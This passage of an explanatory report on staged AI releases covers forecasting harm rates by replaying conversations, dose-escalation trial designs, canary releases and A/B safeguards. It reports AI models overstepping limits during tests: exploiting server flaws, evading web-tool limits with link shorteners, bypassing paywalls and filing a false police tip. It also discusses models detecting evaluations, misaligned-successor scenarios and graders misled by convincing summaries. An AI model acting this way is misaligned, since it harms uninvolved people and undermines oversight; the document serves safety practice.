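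After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the correction made that method look better. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that one number made the no-change assumption look better than simulation on average, when before it had looked worse.

Williams and colleagues publish the results for all three versions, with the number of categories in which simulation scored better:

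| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First filing, 6 March | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Amendment, 20 April | 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The *p*-values come from a test that assumes the two methods are equally good, so the difference between their scores in each category could just as easily have favoured the other one. Nine categories give 512 possible combinations of winners, and *p* is the share of them in which simulation does at least as well on average as it actually did. That was 3 of 512 after the amendment and 24 of 512 after the corrections. The second figure is still below the usual 5% limit, but the researchers no longer call the result confirmatory because they chose the final analysis after seeing the data.

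The first row matters most for a release decision because it is closest to what OpenAI knew at launch. The forecasts in that row supported neither comparison. The system card's estimates also look weak. They had the right direction in only 4 of 11 content categories when compared with the study's live rates, though this check is rough because the study and the card give somewhat different rates for GPT-5.2.

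The full history shows how much of the method's success in the April version depended on improvements made after launch and on faulty inputs. A reader who saw only that version would have thought the method had passed a strict test. The history also makes the researchers more credible, because both corrections counted against their own method. OpenAI's announcement is less informative because it calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered without mentioning the April amendment, and it compares them with the previous model's rates only where rates changed most.

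When a developer amends a plan, it should date the change, explain it and state who had already seen which data. It should also publish the results under the old plan beside those under the new one.

### Whether the model could recognise the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and replayed conversations give it fewer clues than traditional tests do. The researchers collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in traditional tests, live conversations and replayed ones, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 which were tests. The copies identified 98.9 to 100% of the traditional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. They flagged 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the flagged live conversations seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

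The researchers also looked for signs of awareness in the model's reasoning. In tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing or grading it in 62 to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in live use. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the live rate. This is good evidence that replaying real conversations removes the most obvious clues that the model is being tested, at least for GPT-5.2. A more capable model might detect subtler ones.

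### No rate decided the launch

None of the three hypotheses set a safety standard for releasing GPT-5.4. Two concerned the accuracy of the forecasts, so OpenAI could have confirmed both by correctly predicting a very high harm rate. The third could have revealed a new problem, but only after launch, and the study's plan doesn't specify what would happen if it did.

The system card comes closer to a decision rule. In it, OpenAI wrote that if it had seen "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories, it would have investigated further and judged the model more cautiously. It gave no figure for "substantial" and did not say that any result would stop the launch. In the later announcement, OpenAI said that simulation has informed deployment decisions, but again named no rate that would change a decision.

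The next releases did not close this gap. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the forecasting system "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and concluded that the model "meets our safety bar". The card does not give a number for that bar. It also tests whether each rate differs significantly from the old one, not whether the difference stays within a set margin. OpenAI had by then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against live use. Keeping the measures fixed until the check was complete would have prevented this.

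By September, OpenAI had alignment tests that could block a model from internal use. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists these tests separately from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This comparison is useful, but the overview gives no maximum acceptable number of flags.

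### A forecast for the browser agent

The hypothetical browser-agent company could forecast harm rates as its first stage, before even its own staff use the new version. It would replay old sessions up to a user's request and let the new agent continue from there. It can't run the agent on real websites, because the agent might make the purchases the company wants to prevent.

OpenAI had the same problem with its coding agents and used another model to simulate the responses of files, tools and networks. The researchers gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then had a third model pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. When the simulator had all these aids, the third model picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random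 guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time. Online shops may be harder to simulate than code because prices and stock change constantly.

The company should first replay old sessions with the old agent. If the simulated rate differs greatly from the known 5 per 10,000, the company knows the simulation is faulty before it relies on a forecast for the new agent. OpenAI ran this check on GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 and found a median error of 1.2-fold.

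Then the company needs a rule for acting on the forecast. Its ceiling is 10 per 10,000 sessions, so a forecast above 10 stops the release. A forecast below 10 allows only a small live stage, because even a modest forecasting error could mean the true rate is above the ceiling. For example, if the forecast is 7 and the true rate is 1.5 times as high, the true rate is 10.5. Simulation is little help for Hypothesis B, the limit on losses that users can't reverse. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a simulated purchase can't show whether a real shop would have refunded the money.

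## Dividing a release into stages

If the forecast is acceptable, the browser-agent company can begin live use, but it still has to decide who uses the new agent first, what the agent may do for them, and what must happen before more people get it. Drug developers make similar decisions when they test a new compound on people. They divide the work into four phases, whose typical sizes vary widely by disease.

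| Phase | Question | Usual size | What permits the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 volunteers or patients | A dose with acceptable side effects |
| II | Does the drug seem to work at that dose? | Up to several hundred patients | Enough sign of benefit to justify a large trial |
| III | How does it compare with a placebo or the standard treatment? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | The regulator's approval to sell the drug |
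| IV | What rare or late harms appear in ordinary use? | Thousands of patients or more | Nothing follows, but the regulator can still restrict or withdraw the drug |

This order keeps the number of people at risk small while investigators know least about the drug. It also reserves expensive phase III trials for drugs that have already shown some promise at a tolerable dose.

### Raising the dose by rule

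In phase I cancer trials, investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that keeps the risk of unacceptable side effects under control. They usually aim for a 20 to 33% chance of such a side effect, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. They accept this risk because the patients are often gravely ill and a dose too weak to work would not help them, but a software company could not defend a similar target.

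The most common way of finding the dose is the 3+3 design, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. Investigators define the side effects that count, then proceed as follows:

1. Treat three patients at the starting dose, one at a time and at least seven days apart.
2. If none of the three has a serious side effect in the first cycle of treatment, give the next three patients the next higher dose.
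3. If one of the three has a serious side effect, treat three more at the same dose. Raise the dose only if none of the extra three has one.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have serious side effects, stop. The dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

If each patient has a probability *p* of a serious side effect, the chance that the trial moves up from a dose is

(1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>

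The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a side effect, and the second is the chance that exactly one does and none of the next three do. The trial moves up 91% of the time when *p* is 10% and 49% of the time when it is 30%. Even a dose that seriously harms half of all patients passes 17% of the time. The rule is weak partly because it uses only the results at the current dose. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* contrasts the rule with the continual reassessment method, in which statisticians fit a model of how toxicity rises with dose and use all the results so far to choose the next dose.

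An AI developer can copy the structure of the 3+3 design, which uses small groups, follows a fixed rule and collects more data at the same level when a result is unclear, but not its numbers. Even if the browser agent caused harm events at the unacceptable rate of 10 per 10,000 sessions, there would be a 99.4% chance of seeing none in six sessions.

### Why the first volunteers should not go together

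On 13 March 2006, investigators at a London hospital gave six healthy young men TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. They gave the infusions in quick succession. All six soon had severe reactions because the drug made their immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory signals. *Living in LALA land* describes the reactions as life-threatening and says they left some of the men with permanent injuries.

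The investigators had calculated the starting dose as a fraction of the amount that seemed harmless in animals. *TGN1412* calls this method "dangerously wrong" in this case, and suggests that a subtle difference between the drug's targets in monkeys and humans may explain the error. If the investigators had treated one man and waited, they would have discovered the error after one injury instead of six. A group of experts led by Sir Gordon Duff investigated the trial and recommended that investigators give a new drug to one person at a time, with a period of observation before the next. Their advice changed how investigators run first trials in humans.

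A simulation of an AI release also relies on a substitute for the real thing, and its estimate can also be wrong by far more than its usual error. When a company switches 1% of a large user base to a new version, thousands of people may use it within the first hour, before anyone has looked at the first session. The browser-agent company should start with one member of staff and read the complete log before letting a few more begin. How long it waits should depend on how long the harm takes to appear. An unrequested purchase appears in the log immediately, while the emotional dependence that some ChatGPT users developed took weeks.

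### What a dose of AI consists of

Researchers running a drug trial choose the number of patients and the dose separately. A percentage rollout is like adding patients without changing the dose. Doubling the number of users should roughly double the number of harm events, but the risk per session stays the same. The kind of user also matters. Staff know the product's weaknesses and report odd behaviour, whereas customers bring unfamiliar tasks, and a few may be vulnerable or malicious.

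Three other dimensions are closer to a dose, because they change what can go wrong in a single session. The first is the system's permissions and tools. An agent that can read a web page can mislead its user, and one that can also make payments can spend the user's money. Some misbehaviour may not appear until a system has such powers. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that an AI might consider ambitious strategies only once it is clearly working in the real world with more freedom to act. The second is how long the system works unsupervised, since longer work gives an early mistake more time to grow before anyone sees it. The third is the strength of the safeguards, since weakening them raises the dose even if nothing else changes.

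A company that changes several of these at once may not be able to tell what effect each change had. Suppose that letting the browser agent pay without asking would raise its harm rate from 5 to 10 per 10,000 sessions, and that a new safeguard would halve the rate. If the company introduces both together, the rate stays at 5 and the new permission looks harmless. Months later, the company removes the safeguard because users find it annoying, and the rate rises to 10.

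A company can test a new permission and a new safeguard together by randomly dividing sessions into four groups that get neither change, only the permission, only the safeguard, or both. This lets it estimate each effect separately, but it takes more sessions, and one group gets the permission without the safeguard. If the permission could cause serious harm, it is safer to introduce the safeguard first.

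### Four stages for the browser agent

Replaying old sessions exposes nobody, so the invented company's live stages begin after it.

| Stage | Question | Exposure | Permissions | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff | Does the agent have obvious faults on real websites? | Employees, starting with one | At first, staff approve every consequential action; later, the old version's permissions | No irreversible loss, and a tested fix for every unrequested action |
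| 2. Invited customers | Do other people's tasks cause failures that staff never saw? | Customers who agree to close monitoring | The old version's permissions | No irreversible loss, and no evidence that refutes Hypothesis A |
| 3. Random share | Do unrequested consequential actions stay within the safety margin? | A small random share of users, with a control group on the old version | The old version's permissions | The data support Hypothesis A |
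| 4. Everyone | Do irreversible losses stay below 1 per 100,000 sessions? | All users, in growing shares | The old version's permissions | The data support Hypothesis B; only then may the company add permissions |

The number of sessions in each stage depends on the rates it has to distinguish. The first two stages have too few sessions to show that the agent meets Hypothesis A. They can only catch gross failures, but a clean result is enough to start the next stage. A monitoring board independent of the product team should see the results at each gate.

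The company tests the change in permissions on its own staff, whom it can easily compensate for any losses. Stage 3 changes both the number and the kind of users, since a random share includes people the company would never have invited. The company can still interpret the result because the control group consists of similar people using the old version at the same time.

The new agent can also work unattended for longer than the old one. The company keeps this ability switched off for the whole release, then releases it separately, stage by stage. If the company introduced both together, it could not tell whether a rise in the harm rate came from the new model or from the longer sessions.

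### Whether staff should go first

Staff are convenient first users because the company can watch them closely and withdraw the system within minutes. They are unrepresentative of later users, but later stages can correct that. A more serious objection to starting with staff is that a powerful model may be most dangerous inside the company that built it, where it can reach the code, the computing clusters and the training of its successors. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that AI companies use their own models to secure the systems those models run on.

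*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release while a company keeps using a model internally. Its example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, the heads of the company and the government defer to that successor. In this story, a gate before public release comes too late to prevent any of this. A delay also widens the gap between the models the public knows about and those the company uses.

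The law may not fill this gap. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined frontier AI regulation enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that some frameworks cover only external deployment, which could leave internal systems without any obligations.

The case for releasing externally first is strong only for models that could do much of a lab's research or damage its security. It does not apply to a shopping agent with no access to its maker's systems. Releasing externally first also has a drawback, because outsiders can misuse a model as soon as they have it. The risk of internal use depends on what employees let the model do. Booking a train with the browser agent gives it no more power than a customer would, but letting a model change the company's training code gives it far more. A developer can let staff try the ordinary product first, then a limited group of outsiders, and give the model access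 to the company's research systems only after both. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends at least testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

### Testing is also exposure

A stage plan that starts with the first user can miss harm that happens earlier. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The test exposed no customers to the model, but in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real organisations and people who had not agreed to take part, according to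 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of milder cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

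The sensitive form was a police tip line. Anthropic had set a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip about someone it claimed to have seen nearby. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip was dated 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so it did little damage. The 72-day delay is more worrying for anyone planning stages, because waiting a few days between groups of users has little benefit if the company takes ten weeks to notice a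 harm.

Searching past records did not reliably find such cases either. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's work to build up monitoring of its internal agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. In October it cut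 off all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

These incidents also undermine an assumption behind dose escalation, that a lower dose is safer. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one, a model could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Removing a permission can therefore create a new kind of harm if the agent's task still requires that permission. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable before they begin.

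The browser-agent company should count every session that can reach a live website as exposure, including its own tests, and apply the same logging and stopping rules to all of them. It should run early tests on copies of websites and give the agent a list of permitted actions, because a list of forbidden actions will probably miss some that should be on it. It should also check that the agent stops and reports when a task needs an action that is not permitted.

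### When the system changes during a stage

An AI developer may change its model, instructions or safeguards several times in a month, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a phase III trial, which can take years. A company that restarted its release after every change might never finish, or might put off useful repairs to protect its data, but if it never restarted, it could end up approving a system it had hardly tested.

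Suppose the browser agent completes 20,000 sessions in stage 3 at a rate of 5 harm events per 10,000. The company then installs a new model with a rate of 15 per 10,000, runs another 5,000 sessions and pools the results. The combined rate is about 7 per 10,000, which is below the ceiling of 10 even though the new model exceeds it.

The company therefore needs to decide in advance what counts as a new version. If it changes the model weights or adds a tool or permission, the release returns to stage 1. If it changes the agent's standing instructions or safeguards, it replays old sessions and restarts the current stage's count. An urgent safeguard goes live immediately, but the count still restarts, because a new restriction might lead to workarounds. A change that can't affect the agent's behaviour, such as recolouring a button that only opens the help page, doesn't restart the count. The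 company can save time by making non-urgent changes together between stages.

Freezing part of a fast-moving system is inconvenient but possible. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month to the environments in which it trains its production models so that it could repair them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults during the freeze.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes testing a system while it changes. It argues that freezing a language model gives a false sense of stability, because the results also depend on the model's users, its interface and the surrounding work. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives an example of this dependence. A program that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists in a large retrospective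 study failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections led it to reject images or time out.

Under a proposal called dynamic deployment, the model can keep learning from patient outcomes, expert reviews and user feedback while investigators monitor it continuously. The trial evaluates the whole system, including how it updates itself, and can compare it with a control group.

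Rosenthal and colleagues cite the continual reassessment method as a precedent, but it supports only part of their proposal. That method adjusts the dose of an unchanging drug as results come in. Dynamic deployment changes the treatment itself, so good results from March may be weak evidence about the system in June. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* describes a more cautious cycle in which investigators analyse interim results, update the algorithm and validate it again before continuing. Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that continual learning may be too risky for systems that act with no human in the loop. The browser agent nearly fits that description, so its maker should keep each version fixed within a stage.

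### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Medical AI has an intermediate stage that would also be useful for agents, but developers can only partly copy it. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* distinguishes studies on historical data, "silent" deployments and systems that doctors use in care. In a silent deployment, the software makes predictions about current patients, but these do not influence treatment. This works because a prediction leaves the patient unchanged. A browser agent's second step, however, depends on how the website responded to its first. The company can therefore silently record the action the new agent would take next, but it cannot learn how the whole task would have ended.

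Another difference is that trial volunteers agree to the risk and mostly bear it themselves, whereas an AI system can harm someone who has never heard of it. The false homicide tip could have done so if the police had believed it.

Above all, a drug trial is not designed to measure deliberate misuse. A drug's side effects depend on biology, but a person who wants to use an AI system for fraud can choose when to act. They can stay away during a closely monitored preview, learn from other people's attempts and start after general release. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use the browser agent to steal from others. A preview with 1,000 ordinary users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and the chance would be even lower if the company chose its users carefully. A release to a million users would include about ten such people, and any method that worked could spread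 to many more. The early stages can show how often the agent fails people who use it in good faith. To learn how well it resists misuse, the company has to pay skilled testers to attack it before opening the later stages.

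## Comparing the new version with the old one in live use

In stage 3, the browser-agent company gives the new agent to a random share of its users and keeps a control group on the old one. Large software firms make similar comparisons every day through canary releases. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter written for the engineers who keep online services running, describes the procedure:

1. Send a small share of traffic to the new version and leave the rest on the old one.
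2. Record errors separately for each version.
3. Compare the versions on a few measures that reflect real trouble for users, such as failed requests and slow responses.
4. If the new version is clearly worse, pause and roll back. Otherwise, widen the share and compare again.

Google illustrates the second step with a new version that fails 20% of requests and gets 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise, but the fault is obvious when they look at each version separately.

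Google has automated the comparison. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day, sometimes with only five minutes of data. It returns a pass or a fail, and a single failed check fails the release. Davidovič and Beyer think the system has prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report that teams without it have noticeably more such outages. This comparison between teams is weaker than the ones the system makes, because nobody assigned teams to the system at random and careful teams may be more likely to use it. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

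Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses a system that looks for sudden faults in the hour after each update and for slower ones over 30 days. One fault took more than 32 hours to appear. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, report that over eight months the system caught 155 critical failures in software on customers' host machines, and that no bad update to this software caused a major outage. About one in 13 of the system's decisions to stop an update was a false alarm. These results are impressive, but they depend on people noticing a major outage, whereas an AI system can do harm for months without anyone reporting it.

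### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. The company already used staged release for new code in its Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks. The code went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out frequent files of detection rules, which it classed as configuration data. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists staged deployment for these files only as a remedy to be introduced after the crash.

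CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule that had 21 fields, although the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm in CrowdStrike's tests or its first four live releases because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. On 19 July the company released a rule with a real condition in that field, the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the file because it was also written for 21 values. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the sensors back online.

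A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to successively larger groups, waiting between them, and gives customers more control over when they accept updates.

The company had trusted the July update partly because earlier updates had gone well. But none of the earlier rules had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it. Similarly, 10,000 browser sessions without a purchase provide no evidence about how an agent handles payments.

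An AI developer could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake by releasing new models in stages but not the instructions and settings around them. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the software around its models that worsened its coding agent, Claude Code, for some users, even though the model weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the last fix to 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) explains that each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Google advises engineers to run only one canary at a time, partly to avoid this kind of confusion.

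### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Google calls it risky to replace the old version outright and compare harm rates before and after the release, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measure. After a Monday release, for example, engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend. Azure's customers create more virtual machines on weekdays, so failures rise then regardless of what Microsoft releases.

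Suppose the old browser agent causes 5 harm events per 10,000 sessions in October and 9 in December, when people do more shopping. If the company switches to an equally safe agent on 1 December, the new agent will seem to have nearly doubled the rate. If it switches to a worse agent in January, the end of the shopping season could hide the increase.

Lindon and Malek (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, borrow an example from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which testers compare two guns in gusty wind. If the testers fire both guns at the same moment, the wind affects both shots equally, and the gun with more hits is probably the better one. Similarly, if both versions of an agent run at the same time, differences between seasons and weekdays affect both equally.

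Even then, the comparison can mislead if different kinds of people use the two versions. Suppose the volunteers for a beta are experienced users, and the old agent's rate among them is 3 per 10,000 instead of the usual 5. If the new agent's rate among these volunteers is 5, the company will see no change from its usual figure, although their risk has risen by two thirds. Random assignment removes this problem because the groups then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has measured.

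The company can check the assignment by counting the users in each group. Suppose it assigned 102,000 users with equal probability but has data for only 100,000 of them, 49,000 with the new agent and 51,000 with the old one. If data went missing equally often in both groups, the chance of a gap this large would be less than one in a billion. The likely cause is a fault. Perhaps the new agent loses its log when it crashes. In that case the missing sessions may be the worst ones, and the company should fix the fault before it looks at harm rates.

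### Choosing what to randomise

The company can randomly assign single sessions, whole users or whole organisations.

| Unit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The same people use both versions, so the groups are very similar | What one version does can affect a later session with the other |
| User | Each person has a consistent experience | Colleagues and relatives can still affect one another |
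| Organisation | People who share accounts and documents have the same version | There are fewer units, and one large customer can sway the result |

In Google's example of the problem with sessions, the new version's answer to one request changes the user's next request, which goes to the old version. Browser agents have more ways to interfere with each other, because one session can leave behind a changed password, a full shopping basket or a new calendar entry. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) describes how Netflix avoids some of this by assigning whole devices to one version and testing the results as they arrive.

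*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to choose a unit of assignment that matches how participants influence each other. The browser-agent company should therefore assign private customers individually and business customers by organisation.

Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and they cover trials that randomly give people access to AI or withhold it, not comparisons between two versions. Much of their advice still applies, though. For instance, both groups should see the same interface apart from the AI itself. If the new agent came with a clearer confirmation screen, the company could not tell whether the agent or the screen had changed the harm rate.

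### Which measures can block a launch

A new version may book trips faster, please its users and cause more unrequested purchases. The company needs to decide in advance whether the first two can make up for the third. Spotify's answer is that they can't. According to Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, the company releases a change only if all of these conditions hold:

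- At least one measure of success improves significantly.
- Every "guardrail" measure passes a non-inferiority test against its own margin.
- No measure gets significantly worse.
- Checks on the experiment itself, such as the number of users in each group, find no fault.

OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025, when it let good A/B results for GPT-4o outweigh its testers' unease.

Each veto adds another chance for an acceptable version to fail. If ten independent guardrails would each pass an acceptable version 80% of the time, all ten would pass it only 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 11% of the time. For all ten to pass it 80% of the time, each would have to pass it about 98% of the time, which takes much more data. The browser-agent company should therefore reserve its vetoes for serious harms. In stage 3, Hypothesis A has a veto, but a clear rise in complaints or refunds leads to a pause while people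 investigate.

A veto also has to hold when staff are impatient. Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's engineers have sometimes ignored a failed check and released a broken version. Google's checking system also adapts to past results, so if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, it eventually classes the fault as normal. The browser-agent company should require a written explanation before anyone repeats a failed stage and keep the limits fixed however often the agent fails.

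### How long to run the comparison

LinkedIn has published unusually detailed rules for widening a release. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, explain that the site runs more than 5,000 experiments a year and raises the share of users in steps, typically chosen from 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The early steps serve to limit damage. The step at 50% serves to measure the effect, because if a share *q* of users gets the new version, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

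1 / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

This is smallest when *q* is one half. At 1% it is about 25 times as large.

Testing a change on more users for a shorter time can do less harm. Xu and colleagues describe a change that cuts revenue by 1%. A test on 10% of users can't detect the loss even after two weeks, by which time it has done as much damage as 1.4 days of full release. A test on 50% of users detects the loss in two days and does only as much damage as one day of full release. This works for revenue because LinkedIn can measure it quickly and stop the test. But the browser-agent company needs time to review sessions, and half its users could suffer many losses before it finished.

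LinkedIn's default of expanding a release when results are unclear is also wrong for serious harms. If the early data are still inconclusive after seven days, its algorithm recommends releasing the feature to a larger share of users. The algorithm allows up to a 20% chance of clearing a feature that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that LinkedIn can spot bad experiments quickly. When they replayed the rules on 484 past experiments, they found that the rules would have halved the time needed to reach 50% of users. The replay tested speed and consistency, but it could not show how many harmful changes would have got through. A company whose product can lose its users' money should wait when the result is unclear.

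LinkedIn keeps an experiment at 50% for at least a week, so that it includes occasional users as well as heavy ones. It runs the experiment longer if people are still getting used to a change. With AI, harm can increase as users become familiar with the system. New users of the browser agent may read every confirmation request, then stop reading them once they trust the agent. Suppose the harm rate is 4 per 10,000 in a user's first week, then 6, 9 and 12 in the next three. The average is about 8, which is below the ceiling of 10, but the latest rate is above it. The company should therefore report rates by how long each person has used the new agent, and should not end a stage while those rates are still rising.

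To measure slower effects, LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for over a month after the main test. The browser-agent company could do the same near the end of stage 4, provided the old agent is still secure.

### When someone has to judge the harm

A crash leaves an error in the log, but a browser agent that books the wrong date leaves much the same log as one that books the right date. Somebody has to read the session and compare it with the user's request. Automatic checks can miss even a general decline in quality. In an earlier investigation, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes. The company's privacy practices also made the reports harder to investigate.

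Grading errors are most dangerous when they differ between versions. Suppose the old agent's true rate of harm events is 5 per 10,000 and the new agent's is 10, but the new agent also writes more convincing summaries of what it did. If an automated grader catches 80% of the old agent's harm events and 40% of the new agent's, it finds 4 per 10,000 for each, and the comparison hides the fact that the true rate doubled.

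In principle, the company can correct for this. If the grader catches a share *s* of the real events and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless sessions, then

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If 14 of every 10,000 sessions are flagged, *s* (the share of harmful sessions that are flagged) is 40%, and *f* (the rate of false flags) is 10 per 10,000 sessions, then the true harm rate is about 10 per 10,000. But if *f* is actually 12 per 10,000, the true rate is only about 5. The correction is too sensitive to errors in *f* to rely on while *f* is as large as the harm rate. If people check every flagged session, *f* falls almost to zero and the main unknown is *s*.

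Reading unflagged sessions at random is a slow way to estimate *s*. The grader in this example misses 6 of the new agent's harm events per 10,000 sessions, so reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged sessions would have a 55% chance of finding none of them. The company can learn more by adding sessions with known harm events to those the grader reviews and counting how many it catches. These sessions need to come from both agents, because the old agent's sessions would not reveal that the new agent's summaries lead the grader to miss harm events.

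Human graders can be biased too, especially if they know which version they are judging. The 2026 guidelines recommend removing clues about the version, shuffling the order and using graders who have no other role in the study. The guidelines also recommend setting a minimum level of agreement in advance and checking whether graders' standards drift.

Rare harms cause another problem for canary methods. Davidovič and Beyer warn that tests of relative change behave "extremely poorly" when the normal value is close to zero. If the old agent caused no irreversible losses last week and the new one caused one, the relative increase is infinite, but the evidence is weak. A fixed limit, like the one in Hypothesis B, avoids dividing by zero, although it takes far more sessions to test.

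### When the two versions affect each other

A control group shows what would have happened without the new version only if the new version doesn't affect it. Suppose the new agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar by mistake, and a colleague's old agent then books a train for the wrong day. Reviewers will count a harm event against the old agent. If such cases raise the old agent's rate from 5 to 7 per 10,000 while the new agent's is 10, the measured increase is 3 instead of 5. That is within the safety margin, so with enough data the new agent would pass the comparison. Google therefore advises engineers to check absolute limits as well. The company's fixed ceiling of 10 per 10,000 is one such limit.

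Users can also contaminate the control group by switching versions. If a fifth of the control group switches to the new agent, the group's rate rises from 5 to 6, and the measured increase falls from 5 to 4. The guidelines recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in the group to which they were assigned. This is cautious when testing for a benefit, because switching makes the benefit look smaller, but in a safety test switching makes the harm look smaller and the new version more likely to pass.

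The guidelines' secondary analysis partly solves this. It divides the measured increase by the difference between the groups in the share of people who used the new version. Here that is 4 / (100% − 20%) = 5, the true increase. The company should report both figures, and preferably prevent switching. It should also count how many people leave each group, because users who have a bad experience may stop using the agent and so be missing from later data.

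### Whether users should have a say

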